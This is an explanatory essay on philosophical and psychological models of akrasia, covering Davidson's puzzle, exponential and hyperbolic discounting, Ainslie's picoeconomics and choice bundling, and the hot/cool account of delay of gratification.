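# Multiple-self and competing-motivation models of akrasia

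## What akrasia is and why it is a puzzle

Akrasia is acting freely and knowingly against one's own judgement of what is best. For example, a man's alarm rings in time for him to catch a train. He is wide awake and free to get up, and he judges that, all things considered, it would be best to do so. He stays in bed anyway and misses the train. The Greek word roughly means a lack of command over oneself, and philosophers writing in English usually translate it as "weakness of will" or "incontinence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives other familiar examples, such as watching television instead of grading papers.

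Philosophers have argued about such cases since Plato, and economists, psychologists and neuroscientists later joined them. Many of their theories describe a conflict within the man in bed, whether between his present and future selves, between a deliberate system and an impulsive one, or among many parts with their own goals. Opponents of these theories see him as a single agent who weighs warmth against punctuality on one scale.

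A person is akratic only if he acts against his overall judgement of what is best. Someone who picks chocolate mousse over dry cereal, knowing that the cereal is healthier, is not akratic if he thinks the mousse is the better dessert overall. The judgement need not be correct. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, who believes that she ought to finish a doctorate in chemistry, discounts her growing misery, and one day impulsively quits. Emily acts akratically, even though quitting may well be what she has most reason to do.

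### From Socrates to Davidson

In Plato's *Protagoras* (translated 1924), Socrates denies that anyone knowingly does what is worse. Most people, he says, think passions can drag knowledge about like a slave, so that a man often knows what is best but does something else because pleasure overcomes him. Socrates first gets his listeners to agree that a pleasure is bad only when it leads to greater pain or prevents a greater pleasure, so that "good" and "pleasant" name the same thing. He then replaces "pleasure" with "good" in the popular explanation, which becomes the absurd claim that the man did something bad, knowing it was bad, because good overcame him. This can only mean that he accepted a larger evil for the sake of a smaller good, which nobody who saw their sizes correctly would do. Near pleasures look bigger than distant ones, just as near objects do, so Socrates concludes that what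 people call being overcome by pleasure is an error of measurement, a kind of ignorance.

This argument assumes a single scale. If warmth and punctuality are both measured in units of pleasure, it is hard to see why anyone would knowingly take fewer units. The swap no longer works if they are goods of different kinds, or if different processes in the man measure them.

In the *Republic* (translated 1930), Plato has Socrates give a quite different account. It starts from the premise that the same thing will never do or undergo opposites in the same part of itself, at the same time and towards the same object. An archer who seems to push and pull the bow at once is pushing with one hand and pulling with the other. Similarly, some thirsty people refuse to drink, so one part of the soul must urge them to drink and another must forbid it. Anger belongs to a third part, as the story of Leontius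 illustrates. Passing the place of execution, he wants to look at the corpses and is disgusted at wanting to, and when he gives in, he curses his own eyes. The soul therefore has a reasoning part, an appetitive part, and a spirited part that normally sides with reason.

Plato's premise shows only that whatever pushes a person one way differs somehow from whatever pushes the other way. It takes more evidence to show that either of them reasons or makes alliances. A pair of kitchen scales with a weight in each pan also has opposite pushes on it, but it doesn't contain two minds. Luke Roelofs, in *You are both one self and many selves*, adds that whether a person in conflict has several selves depends on what a self is. If it is a persona, something that emerges from mental life as a personality or a set of commitments does, then the person may well have several. If it is the substrate that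 makes mental life possible, the conflict happens within one self.

In *States of Character Other Than Virtue and Vice*, the seventh book of his *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle largely agrees with Socrates that passion never overcomes knowledge in the full sense. He distinguishes having knowledge from using it. A man may believe that he should not taste sweet things, and also that everything sweet is pleasant and that this thing is sweet. When he has an appetite, his belief about the thing in front of him is active and the appetite moves his body, but he does not use his general belief that he should abstain. He can still recite it, as a drunk can recite the verses of Empedocles. Yet Aristotle also says that the incontinent man, unlike the vicious one, knows the nature of his acts and is apt to feel remorse.

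The comparison with drunkenness fits some cases badly. J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher, imagined taking two portions of an ice-cream bombe that had been cut into one portion per diner. He does not snatch or lose control of himself; people often succumb, he wrote, "with calm and even with finesse". Austin's example also counts against R. M. Hare, who revived Socrates' denial of akrasia in the 1950s. For Hare, sincerely accepting "I ought to get up" includes accepting the command "let me get up", and accepting a command to oneself means obeying it if one can. Someone who says he ought to get up but stays in bed must then either be unable to rise or mean only that other people would say he ought to. Both happen, but they hardly cover every case.

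Donald Davidson gave the puzzle its modern form in 1970, with three claims that are each hard to deny:

- P1. If someone wants to do A more than he wants to do B, and believes himself free to do either, then he will intentionally do A if he intentionally does either.
- P2. If someone judges that it would be better to do A than B, then he wants to do A more than B.
- P3. There are akratic actions.

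The man judges it better to get up than to stay where he is, so by P2 he wants to get up more than he wants to stay. By P1, he therefore gets up if he intentionally does either. But he intentionally stays where he is.

Davidson kept all three by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. He argued that an all-things-considered judgement is conditional, in this case that getting up is better *in the light of all these reasons*, whereas P2 concerns the unconditional judgement that getting up is better. A detective can grant that all the evidence points to a suspect without yet concluding that the suspect did it. The akratic man likewise judges that his reasons taken together favour getting up, but does not conclude that getting up is better. He does not contradict himself, but he is irrational because he breaks the rule of doing what one judges best on all the available reasons.

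According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most later philosophers think that this fails to explain akrasia. In Michael Bratman's example, Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine, concludes that it would be best to abstain, tells a friend so outright, and keeps drinking. Alfred Mele and others therefore loosen P2. They hold that how strongly a want moves someone can differ from how highly he rates its object, especially when the reward is close. This allows for cases like Sam's, but the more a person's motives differ from his judgement, the harder it is to distinguish him from someone under compulsion, who does not act freely.

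### Broken resolutions and changes of mind

Suppose the man decided the night before to get up at 6.45 because he knew how the bed would feel. By staying in it he also breaks a resolution, and Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, argues that weakness of will is this failure rather than akrasia. For Holton, a resolution is an intention formed partly to defeat desires that one expects to have later, and weakness of will is revising it unreasonably when those desires arrive. Someone who is convinced that he should give up meat but has never intended to is akratic without being weak-willed. He would be weak-willed if he had vowed to stop and kept giving in. Reasonableness matters because some resolutions are silly. A man who resolves to go two days without water, just to see what it feels like, does well to drink when the thirst is far worse than he imagined.

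A person can also break a resolution without being akratic. If the man persuades himself at 6.45 that the next train will do, he breaks his resolution but acts on his present judgement. In The Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, Neil Levy suspects that much ordinary temptation is like this. His example is Nessa, who judges that she ought to work on a promised paper tonight but watches Netflix. On Levy's account, which he calls speculative, a cue that a reward is available conflicts with her brain's prediction that she will not take it, and revising her judgement is one way to remove the conflict. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, a review of Holton's 2009 book, Holton also thinks that people who give in to temptation have typically changed their judgement, while addicts often act against a judgement they still hold.

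Which of these deserves the name "weakness of will" matters less than the difference between them. Radoilska (2012), in *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will*, treats akrasia as the central failure and Holton's kind as an unsuccessful attempt to deal with it. May and Holton (2012), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, ran experiments on how people use the phrase and found that their use depends on a loose cluster of factors. The difference matters in practice because choice experiments record what people pick and when, but seldom what they judge at the moment of picking. Someone who plans to wait for a large reward and then takes a small one has changed course, but his choices alone cannot show whether he acted against his judgement.

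### Utility, discounting and reward

A utility function gives one option a higher number than another exactly when the agent prefers it. A maximizer always picks the available option with the highest number. The numbers record a ranking and need not measure pleasure or any other feeling. A *unified* maximizer chooses according to the same consistent ranking of outcomes at all times and in all bodily states.

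Classical economists link preference, value and choice by axiom. As Nora Heinzelmann points out on The Brains Blog, an economist working in that framework therefore cannot say that someone chose to stay in bed but valued catching the train more. The framework rules out akrasia by assumption, rather than on evidence about people. The economist can still describe a preference that changes over time.

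For this he needs a discount function, the rule by which a reward loses present value as its delay grows. Under exponential discounting every unit of delay multiplies the value by the same factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, so a reward of size A at a delay of D is now worth A × δ^D. In the standard choice experiment the options are a smaller-sooner reward S, due at time s, and a larger-later reward L, due at time l. Seen from an earlier time t, they are worth S × δ^(s−t) and L × δ^(l−t). Divide the second expression by the first and the result is

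(L / S) × δ^(l−s).

The time of viewing, t, has dropped out, so whichever reward is worth more from a distance is still worth more up close, and by the same ratio. Suppose δ is 0.9 per day and the choice is between £60 on day 10 and £100 on day 14. On day 0 these are worth about £20.90 and £22.90; on day 10 they are worth £60 and £65.60. The £100 is worth more both times. With a δ of 0.8, the £60 is worth more both times. Someone with that δ is impatient but never shows a preference reversal, which is a switch from preferring the larger, later reward at a distance to preferring the smaller, sooner one when it is near. Discounting alone can produce a reversal between two sums of money only if the curve falls faster over short delays than over long ones, as the hyperbola in George Ainslie's theory does.

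The proof assumes the same discount rate for both rewards. Heinzelmann's diner, who resolves to skip dessert to get a good night's sleep and then orders it, may discount food and sleep at different rates. If dessert loses half its value with every hour of delay and sleep loses only a tenth, she can prefer sleep in the afternoon and dessert at the table, even though both discount curves are exponential. (Heinzelmann has the diner discount dessert *less* steeply than sleep, which at constant rates would shift her preference towards sleep as dessert approached.) A reversal between two different goods is therefore weaker evidence about the shape of the curve than a reversal between two sums of money.

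Discount curves alone cannot explain some failures of patience. For example, a child decides to wait for a second marshmallow but gives in after several minutes. The single marshmallow was available all along and the remaining wait for two was getting shorter, so waiting should have become more attractive. Researchers who model such cases add another factor, such as uncertainty or a visceral impulse.

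Reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn to act from rewards and punishments, distinguishes reward from value. Julia Haas, in the same Brains Blog collection, defines reward as the intrinsic desirability of a stimulus and value as the total future reward that an agent can expect from a given state. Standing on a cold floor is not rewarding in the way that lying under warm blankets is, but it can have high value because of the rewards it leads to. In the usual notation, value is the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the r's are successive rewards and γ is a discount factor. This formula discounts future rewards exponentially, so a learner that estimated value correctly and acted on it would show no preference reversals either.

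### Several inputs, several valuations or several agents

A person in conflict may have several inputs to one valuation, several valuations, or several agents inside him. People often treat evidence for a weaker one of these claims as evidence for a stronger one.

Valuation is the process that assigns each option the worth on which choice depends. With several inputs and one valuation, warmth, tiredness and fear of the boss all raise or lower the worth of staying in bed, and the man acts on the total. Agnes Moors, another contributor to The Brains Blog, explains smoking in roughly this way. The smoker wants both to stay healthy and to relieve stress, and she may think one cigarette is more likely to bring relief now than skipping it is to prevent illness later. The sign of a single valuation is that everything trades off at consistent rates. If ten more minutes in bed are worth £2 to the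 man, and he would walk to the station in the rain to save £2, then he should accept the wet walk for the ten minutes. His options should also rank in the same order at any given moment, whether measured by his choices, the prices he would pay or any brain signal that tracks worth.

In models with several valuations, two or more processes each assign a value to the same option, and they can disagree. A rule then determines which process controls action. Haas describes three systems: a hardwired system of approach and withdrawal, a habitual system that stores which actions have been rewarded before, and a deliberative system that works through consequences. On the theory she adopts, control goes to whichever system is likely to be most accurate in that kind of situation, even if another predicts a higher value. A person can therefore rate A above B and still do B. Davidson, lying in bed, once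 remembered that he had not brushed his teeth, judged it better on the whole to stay there, and got up and brushed them anyway. Haas attributes this to the habitual system. Her explanation assumes that such judgements come from the deliberative system, which she calls plausible.

The classic test is devaluation, in which an experimenter trains an animal to press a lever for food, feeds it until it is full, and watches whether it still presses. If it stops, the process behind the pressing took account of the food's value, but if it continues, something else is in control. Moors warns that this may be another goal. For example, people who eat past fullness under stress may be eating to relieve the stress. The convincing result would be for one animal, at one moment, to show one response that follows the food's new value and another that follows its old value, with no further goal explaining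 the difference.

Finding several agents within one person would be a much larger discovery. A subagent has its own objective and pursues it partly against the other parts, so it must anticipate them, block them or come to terms with them. A single agent can precommit, although people often cite precommitment as evidence of subagents. A man who knows his hand will reach for the snooze button can put his alarm clock across the room for the same reason he would fence a pond, without the hand having any plans of its own. Stronger evidence would show strategy on both sides. The part that wants sleep would, for example, find reasons the night before to leave the clock where it was, and change its tactics when the precautions changed. Or the two parts would agree to get up early on weekdays and late on Saturdays, and keep the bargain for exactly as long as each did better with it than without it.

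A coalition, meaning an agent whose behaviour results from such bargaining or competition, must also make choices that fit no single ranking. To test for this, an experimenter has to specify in advance what counts as the same outcome. If bread when hungry and bread when full count as different outcomes, a unified maximizer can want the first and refuse the second. If outcomes at different moments always count as different, some ranking will fit any behaviour. Choices that fit no ranking may still come from random error, or from two valuations that alternately control behaviour without either pursuing anything against the other.

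## Selves at different times: Ainslie's picoeconomics

A man wants at night to catch a morning train, but when morning comes he stays in bed and misses it. George Ainslie, an American psychiatrist, has built a theory of self-defeating behaviour on such changes of preference. He treats a single person as a marketplace in which rewards compete for control of behaviour, and he calls the theory picoeconomics because it works on a smaller scale than microeconomics. In *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie and Monterosso argue that all these rewards must compete in one currency, since nobody could choose between two things without a common scale. Socrates agrees in the *Protagoras*, but he blames ignorance for the bad choice. On their view, the man may know exactly how large both rewards are and still rank them differently in the morning, because the value of a reward rises sharply just before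 it arrives.

### Why preferences reverse

Ainslie uses a formula from the psychologist James Mazur, which describes a hyperbola:

V = A / (1 + kD)

V is the present value of a reward, A is its value with no delay, D is the delay, and k measures how impatient the person is. If k is 1 and delays are in days, putting a reward off from today until tomorrow halves its value. Putting it off from the fifth day to the sixth reduces its value by only a seventh. With exponential discounting, it would lose the same fraction of its value both times.

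Suppose someone can have a reward of 50 now or 100 in 1.2 days. The 50 is worth 50 to him now, and the 100 is worth 100/2.2, or about 45.5, so he takes the 50. Five days earlier, the 50 was worth 50/6, or about 8.3, and the 100 was worth 100/7.2, or about 13.9, so he would have chosen the 100. Neither reward has changed, and he has learned nothing new about them.

The formula also gives the moment of the switch. If the smaller reward is S, the larger is L and the gap between them is g, he prefers the larger one for as long as the smaller is further away than

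S × g / (L − S) − 1/k.

In the example this comes to 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 days, so he changes his mind a little under five hours before he can have the 50. If the result is negative, he never changes his mind. For example, someone with a k of 0.5 would wait for the 100 even with the 50 in front of him.

Ainslie often asks groups of people to choose between a cheque for $100 that they can cash now and one for $200 that they can cash in three years. Dion Scott-Kakures, reviewing Ainslie's 2001 book *Breakdown of Will*, repeats his report that more than half usually take the $100. When Ainslie moves both dates six years further off, virtually everyone takes the $200, as the formula implies. With these amounts, preference switches when the earlier cheque is 3 − 1/k years away. That is less than three years however impatient the person is, so at six years everybody should want the $200.

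A show of hands about hypothetical cheques is weak evidence, but Ainslie and Monterosso also cite an experiment by Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein in which more than 90% of participants switched from preferring a smaller, earlier cash award to preferring a larger, later one as the delays to both grew. Animals show the same pattern. Ainslie (2006), in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, gives the animal results special weight because people in experiments often give the answer they think is rational, while pigeons have no such beliefs to influence their choices. Some researchers doubt that the human data show preferences changing as time passes. Other discount curves also produce reversals, including the beta-delta function that many economists favour.

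Hyperbolic discounting seems poorly suited to an animal that makes plans. Ainslie explains it by proposing that people judge added delay as they judge added brightness or weight, in proportion to what is already there. An extra day seems longer when added to no delay than when added to a month. This does little harm to a species whose instincts make hoarding or dam-building rewarding in themselves, but it becomes a problem for an animal that has to use foresight to work for distant rewards.

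### Tying one's own hands

Someone who expects his preference to reverse has a reason to interfere with his later choice while he still prefers the larger reward. In 1974 Ainslie showed that pigeons can learn to do this. His birds could peck a key to get a small amount of food at once, or refrain and get a larger amount after a delay, and they regularly pecked. He then gave them an earlier chance to peck another key, which would prevent the small reward from being offered. Some of the birds that always took the small reward when it was offered learned to peck this earlier key, and so forced themselves to wait. They didn't peck it when doing so left the small reward available, which means they weren't pecking it for its own sake.

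Only a minority of the pigeons learned this. There is little reason to think even those birds knew of their own weakness, and the theory doesn't require it. When the earlier key lit up, both rewards were still some way off and the pigeons valued the larger one more, so pecking was the more attractive response at that moment.

People do similar things when they keep only healthy food in the house or tell their friends that they have given up meat. The economist David Laibson has suggested that this is why many savers like investments that are hard to cash in. Such measures can be expensive and are sometimes unavailable. People may also evade them. Scott-Kakures imagines a smoker who has told everyone that he is quitting and then starts taking long drives alone in the country.

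### Choosing a whole series at once

Since Aristotle, writers on self-control have advised people to choose by principle rather than case by case. Ainslie's formula gives a reason this might work. Suppose the choice between 50 and 100 will come up again in five days, and the person has to settle both choices now. Two small rewards are worth 50 + 8.3 = 58.3, and two large ones are worth 45.5 + 13.9 = 59.3. He therefore prefers the two large rewards, although he would have taken the 50 if choosing for today alone. This effect, called bundling, works because the later pair of rewards is still far enough away for size to matter more than the extra delay.

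Bundling would not change an exponential discounter's preference. If each day of delay halves a reward's value, the reward of 100 is worth 43.5 today and the smaller reward is worth 50. When two pairs are bundled, the large rewards total 44.9 and the small ones total 51.6. The large rewards are worth 87% as much as the small ones in both cases, and the ratio would be the same in a series of a thousand pairs.

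Under hyperbolic discounting, how much bundling increases patience depends on the timing of the rewards. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, spaced the rewards evenly, so that each smaller reward came one fixed interval before its larger alternative. Suppose that one such interval halves the value of a reward. Someone making a single choice would be indifferent between 50 now and 100 after the interval. For the same person to be indifferent between bundles, each smaller reward would have to be about 59 in a bundle of three and about 68 in a bundle of nine. Bundling therefore increases patience, but a large increase requires a long series.

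Ainslie reports that Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested the idea on college students, who faced five weekly choices between a sum of money immediately and a larger sum a week later. Students who made one decision in the first week for all five choices picked the larger sums substantially more often than those who decided each week. The effect was even bigger when the rewards were pizza. Another group decided each week, but the experimenters suggested to them that their current choice might indicate what they would do later. Their results fell between those of the other two groups. Ainslie has since acknowledged that the effects in such short series, with such small rewards, are not dramatic.

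Rats respond to bundling too. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, gave eight rats a choice of two levers. One lever delivered between 25 and 150 microlitres of sugar water at once, and the other always delivered 150 microlitres after three seconds. The experiment ran for 72 daily sessions. In the sessions at the beginning and end, each press brought a single reward. In the sessions between, it brought the chosen reward three times, at six-second intervals, before the rat could choose again.

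The rats waited more often in bundled sessions, when the rewards came in threes. The difference was clearest when the immediate reward was 50, 75 or 100 microlitres, since the rats nearly always made the same choice with much smaller or larger amounts. The difference was highly significant in the first half of the experiment (F(1, 7) = 31.9, p < .001) and weaker in the second (F(1, 7) = 7.0, p = .03). Rats became full after about 19 choices in bundled sessions, compared with 54 in the others, so the experimenters planned further comparisons using only the early trials of each session.

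Bundling might help smokers most. In *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, Stein, Brown and colleagues found that bundling made smokers give more weight to delayed losses, and that it had a smaller effect on delayed gains. This is encouraging for Ainslie, because the benefit of refusing a cigarette is mostly avoiding later harm.

### The bargain with later selves

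A rat in a bundled session cannot take the quick reward once and then be patient, because the apparatus has tied its choices together. Nobody ties a dieter's meals together, so he has more plans to choose from. With the same numbers as before, their values today are:

| Today | In five days | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 59.3 |
| Small | Large | 63.9 |
| Small | Small | 58.3 |
| Large | Small | 53.8 |

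The most attractive plan is to give in today and be good next time. But in five days he will face the same choice, with the small reward just as close, and giving in "just this once" will again be the most attractive plan. If he gives in every time, he will get only small rewards, even though he would rather get only large ones.

This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the players are the same person on different days. When two people play such a game repeatedly, they can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate. Ainslie grants that a later self cannot retaliate against an earlier one, which is already gone, but he thinks self-prediction takes the place of retaliation. A dieter who sees himself eat cake today becomes less confident that his diet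 will succeed, so he will have less to lose by eating another slice tomorrow.

At a conference in 2003 Ainslie illustrated this with an imaginary game show. He would go along the rows of the audience asking each person to say "cooperate" or "defect", and stop at an unpredictable point after at least twenty turns. A defector would get a euro for herself. A cooperator would earn ten cents for everyone in the room, including herself. A player who cooperates gives up 90 cents, and she comes out ahead only if her example leads to at least ten extra cooperations by later players. Later players have no motive to punish her if she defects. They decide whether cooperating is still worth it based on how the game is going. When Ainslie and two colleagues tried the game with recovering addicts for real money, social pressure mattered more than the payoffs, so the game remains an illustration.

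Patience today is worthwhile only if it makes later patience sufficiently more likely. In the example, choosing the large reward today means giving up 4.5 units, the difference between 50 and 45.5. Choosing the large reward again in five days adds 5.6 units at today's values. If there is only one later choice, patience today has to raise the chance of patience then by 82 percentage points, which is a lot to ask. If there are ten later choices, five days apart, a rise of 21 points in each is enough. A resolution to stop drinking therefore gives a person a stronger reason to abstain today than a resolution about the next two parties.

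Ainslie and Monterosso support the idea with a thought experiment about a smoker who is trying to quit and craves a cigarette. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now, refusing this cigarette seems pointless. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, refusing seems unnecessary. She has a reason to refuse only while her future smoking is in doubt, so they conclude that the cigarette matters as a precedent and not for any physical effect on her later choices. This doesn't quite follow, because by fixing her future, the angel also cancels any physical effect that today's cigarette would have had on tomorrow's craving.

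An older experiment separates the effect of belief from that of alcohol more directly. Ainslie's *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction* (2013) describes how alcoholic volunteers drank either alcoholic punch or a placebo that tasted the same. Those who believed they had drunk alcohol felt craving, and the alcohol itself made no difference. Evidently, a person's beliefs about his own lapse can affect what he wants next. But the experiment measured craving, not whether the drinkers treated one drink as a prediction of their later drinking.

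People do not always treat a choice as a prediction of their later choices. In *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, Khan and Dhar (2007) offered 80 students a free weekend rental of a highbrow or lowbrow film. Half of them also expected to choose another film the following week. Of this group, 80% took a lowbrow film, compared with 57.5% of the students who were choosing only once. The opposite would be expected if merely thinking of a series made people patient. Khan and Dhar attribute the result to optimism, arguing that the students felt less guilty about a silly film this week because they expected to pick a serious one next week. In a separate experiment, people overestimated how virtuous their future choices would be.

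These students behaved like someone who picks the plan worth 63.9 in the table. Their choices are compatible with Ainslie's theory, in which patience depends on believing that today's choice predicts later ones. But the students did not draw that inference even though they had been told a similar choice was coming, so the inference cannot be automatic. It may not even be reasonable when the choice is about a film. Someone trying to stay sober has far more evidence that one evening resembles the next.

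### Clear lines, lapses and compulsions

A person who relies on his own precedents has to decide what counts as one. If he drinks at his sister's wedding, he may be able to say that weddings are special and expect to be sober on Monday. If he also finds something special about Friday, he will soon stop believing his own excuses. "Never before nine in the evening" is therefore a better rule than "not too much", even if he only wants to drink moderately, because it is clear whether he has broken it and he cannot easily reinterpret it while drinking.

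A lapse does more damage than the drink itself would, because it lowers the expectation that was keeping the person from the next drink. Clinicians call the collapse that often follows a first lapse the abstinence violation effect. The damage also seems harder to repair than to cause. Ainslie reports an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on computers that gave them false information about their partner's moves. A defection reduced cooperation more, and for longer, than a cooperative move restored it. The experiment tested cooperation between two people, so it applies to one person's resolutions only by analogy.

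Someone who has lapsed may try to protect his other resolutions by treating the one that failed as a special case. He decides that he can control himself in general but not in front of an audience, or not once he has opened a box of doughnuts. This protects his confidence elsewhere, but in that situation he now has only failures to predict from, and the urge comes to feel irresistible. Ainslie and Monterosso think that some phobias and addictions take hold in this way. They point out that the theory that willpower tires like a muscle does not easily explain why a person fails regularly in one situation and not in others.

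Strong resolve can also do harm. Personal rules work best with things a person can count, such as money or calories, and badly with things like the value of a conversation. Someone who has staked his self-control on a budget may go on saving long after he would be happier spending, because he now judges each purchase mainly by the precedent it sets. Ainslie and Monterosso describe misers, and people who have guarded themselves so strictly against emotion that they can no longer get much out of other people's company. They even suggest that an alcoholic who is very rigid when sober may be better off in the long run with occasional binges than with rules he can never escape. This is a clinical conjecture, but it gives one reason why a person's arguments for an addiction might not be merely excuses.

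### Resolve and suppression

For most of his career Ainslie used "willpower" to mean the bargaining just described. In 2021 he distinguished two things the word can refer to, resolve and suppression. Resolve is the bargaining, in which the person considers the temptation directly but sees more at stake than this one choice. In suppression, the person forms an intention, then keeps his attention away from the alternatives and does not weigh them up again. A child who turns her back on a marshmallow is using suppression.

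Suppression can get someone through a few minutes, or past an urge to scratch. It works poorly against a temptation that lasts all evening, because sooner or later they ask themselves whether the struggle is worth it, and so begin to weigh the alternatives again. Suppression is also tiring because, according to Ainslie, guarding one's attention shuts out more interesting thoughts.

Ainslie argues that resolve need not take effort when a person has no doubt that he will keep to it. His best examples come from Dar and colleagues, who studied two groups of smokers: Orthodox Jews, who give up cigarettes for the Sabbath, and flight attendants, who go without them during flights. Both groups felt strong urges to smoke at other times but none during these periods. Resolve becomes hard again when an exception seems somewhat reasonable and the person has to argue with himself about it.

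Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, accept the distinction but deny that resolve is ever effortless. They argue that the supposed examples of effortless resolve are habits formed by earlier resolve. Ainslie agrees that an old and successful bargain feels like a habit, so the dispute is partly over a word. He would distinguish such habits from mere routines by what happens when they are broken. A man can put his clothes on in a different order one morning without consequence, but if he skips his run twice for no good reason, he may give up running.

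Disagreement remains about whether people can effortlessly resist a temptation they actually feel. The smokers' behavior does not settle this, because they felt no temptation on those occasions. The flight attendants also had an employer's ban to keep them from smoking. Sabbath observance supports Ainslie better, because believers keep the rules partly by choice.

### Does today's choice affect tomorrow's?

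The philosopher Michael Bratman objected to the central theory of Ainslie's earlier book, *Picoeconomics*. As Scott-Kakures presents the objection, a person who abstains on Monday seems only to gain evidence about what he will do on Tuesday. On Tuesday he can predict from Monday's abstinence that he will abstain again, but that prediction is not a reason to abstain. On Monday, if abstaining is only a sign of a sober week and does not help bring one about, abstaining for the sake of the sign is like turning a barometer's needle to "fair" in the hope of better weather.

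Ainslie's model contains an answer, because in it Monday's choice affects Tuesday's by changing what the man believes. A barometer reading has no such effect on the weather. If he drank on Monday, he remembers it on Tuesday and is less confident that he will ever be sober, so he has less to lose by drinking again. If he abstained, he has more to lose. Investors sometimes cause a crash in the same way, when they see a small fall in the price and sell because they expect others to sell.

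This answers the charge that the influence is only imaginary, but it does not explain why the man should trust himself to begin with. His choices will have the force of precedents if he expects to treat each day as one, but not if he expects to decide each day on its own merits, as the students did with their films. Either expectation confirms itself, so he cannot use self-prediction to choose between them. Scott-Kakures therefore asks whether bargaining alone can give the man a rational basis for expecting to abstain, but thinks Ainslie's book may contain an answer.

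Ainslie's remarks on Alcoholics Anonymous suggest how trust in oneself might start from almost nothing. Members resolve to stay sober only for today. Someone who has broken every larger promise to himself may still believe he can keep that one, and each day he keeps it gives him some evidence that he can keep the next. Bratman puts more weight on planning. On his view, a person who makes plans cares about how she will look back on her present decision when the plan is over. Ainslie treats this concern as a form of self-prediction. But a person can want to avoid regret without treating her choice as a sign of what she will do next, so Bratman's suggestion may supply a motive that Ainslie's theory lacks.

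Scott-Kakures also worries that a reversal of preference over time is not akrasia, in which a person acts against a judgement he holds while he acts. The novelist John Cheever wrote in his journals that drink disgusted him in the small hours and that each noon he reached for the whiskey. If he prefers abstinence at three in the morning and whiskey at noon, he is inconsistent over time, but at noon he does what he then prefers.

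Bundling narrows this gap. When someone takes the 50, he still prefers two large rewards to two small ones, by 59.3 to 58.3. Cheever could likewise reach for the bottle at noon while sincerely ranking a sober life above a drunken one. Ainslie goes further and treats the belief that abstaining is better as a weak kind of personal rule, which people state as a fact about value because a fact is harder to renegotiate. That would explain why the belief can survive so many lapses. This view fits less well with someone like Bratman's drinker Sam, who judges that *this* glass is a mistake and seems to mean only that.

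### Are the successive selves agents?

Ainslie writes about both successive selves and "interests", which are agents to different degrees. A successive self is the whole person at a particular time, with all his knowledge and abilities and a ranking of everything he might do. It is certainly an agent in the sense that it can predict what the person will want later and take steps to prevent it, but it is the only self present at that time. When the man lies in bed at 6.45, the self that wanted to catch the train is in the past. It may have left the alarm clock across the room, but it cannot respond to anything he does now. Because the two selves cannot exchange offers, the "bargain" between them is an adjustment to expectations.

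An interest lasts longer and consists of all the behaviour and habits of thought that a person has learned because they lead to a particular reward. Cheever's interest in whiskey was dominant at noon, dormant at night and dominant again the next day, so countermeasures serving it had time to develop. As examples, Ainslie and Monterosso mention money that disappears despite a strict budget, and people who "eat like a bird" but mysteriously gain weight. A person who has lapsed has a motive not to notice, because noticing would weaken his resolve. He may find ways of not noticing by trial and error, and keep them because they make him feel better, without knowing why.

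Such adaptation does not require a planner. When farmers weed rice fields by hand, the barnyard grass that looks most like rice survives, although no plant planned the resemblance. Cheever's excuses could have improved in the same way, with those that worked coming back and those that failed dying out. Showing that an interest is a subagent would require evidence that it can foresee a new precaution and get round it before trial and error has had a chance to work. Ainslie's examples, which come from the clinic and everyday life, do not show this. The smoker on his country drives comes closest, but he could have planned the drives himself, as a whole person who wanted a cigarette at that moment.

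On this theory, a person has only one system of valuation but fails to be a unified maximizer because he applies it from a different point in time whenever he chooses. The conflict comes from the shape of the discount curve. Ainslie and Monterosso note that if people discounted exponentially, their past and future selves would always cooperate, and nobody would need personal rules.

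## Two systems: hot and cold, planner and doer

In Ainslie's theory the man in bed has only one way of valuing things, and he changes his mind because the warmth is now closer in time. Other theorists think two processes are at work in him at 6.45, one producing his reaction to the warm bed and the other his thoughts about the train. Psychologists usually call them hot and cold, while economists speak of a doer and a planner.

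### Hot spots and marshmallows

Metcalfe and Mischel (1999), in *A Hot/Cool-System Analysis of Delay of Gratification*, describe a hot system that is emotional, fast and reflexive, and a cold one (they call it "cool") that is slow, reflective and emotionally neutral. They sketch both as a network. A marshmallow's sweetness, for example, can have both a hot spot, a fragment of feeling that leads straight to an action like grabbing, and a cold node, which records the sweetness as information. Hot spots have no links to one another, so an active one triggers a response with little delay. Cold nodes have many links, and activity can circulate among them while time passes. Because a hot spot and its cold node can activate each other, thinking about how a marshmallow tastes may trigger grabbing, whereas thinking about its shape is unlikely to.

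The hot system develops early in life and the cold system later. Mild stress helps the cold system, but severe stress disables it and strengthens the hot one. Self-control should therefore be worst in small children and in people under severe stress.

The theory grew out of Walter Mischel's experiments on waiting. An experimenter shows a preschool child some treats and leaves the room. If the child waits until she comes back, typically after 15 minutes, he gets two. If he rings a bell, she returns at once and he gets one. In 1970 Mischel and Ebbe Ebbesen expected children to wait longer with the treats in front of them, as a reminder of what they were waiting for. They found the reverse, and further experiments showed how much depended on what the children looked at and thought about:

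| Condition | How long the children waited |
|---|---|
| Treats in view | about 1 minute on average |
| Treats out of sight | 75% waited the full 15 minutes |
| Treats in view, with a Slinky to play with | more than half waited the full 15 minutes |
| Treats in view, after a suggestion to think of something fun | over 12 minutes on average |
| Treats in view, imagined as pictures | almost 18 minutes on average |

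Children also waited almost 17 minutes if they thought about how crunchy and salty pretzels are while waiting for a different treat. The same kind of thought about the treat in front of them made waiting very hard. Evidently, hot thoughts did no harm as long as they were about something out of reach. This helps explain why a child decides to wait and then gives in, even though the remaining wait for the second marshmallow is getting shorter. His attention may have drifted back to the taste.

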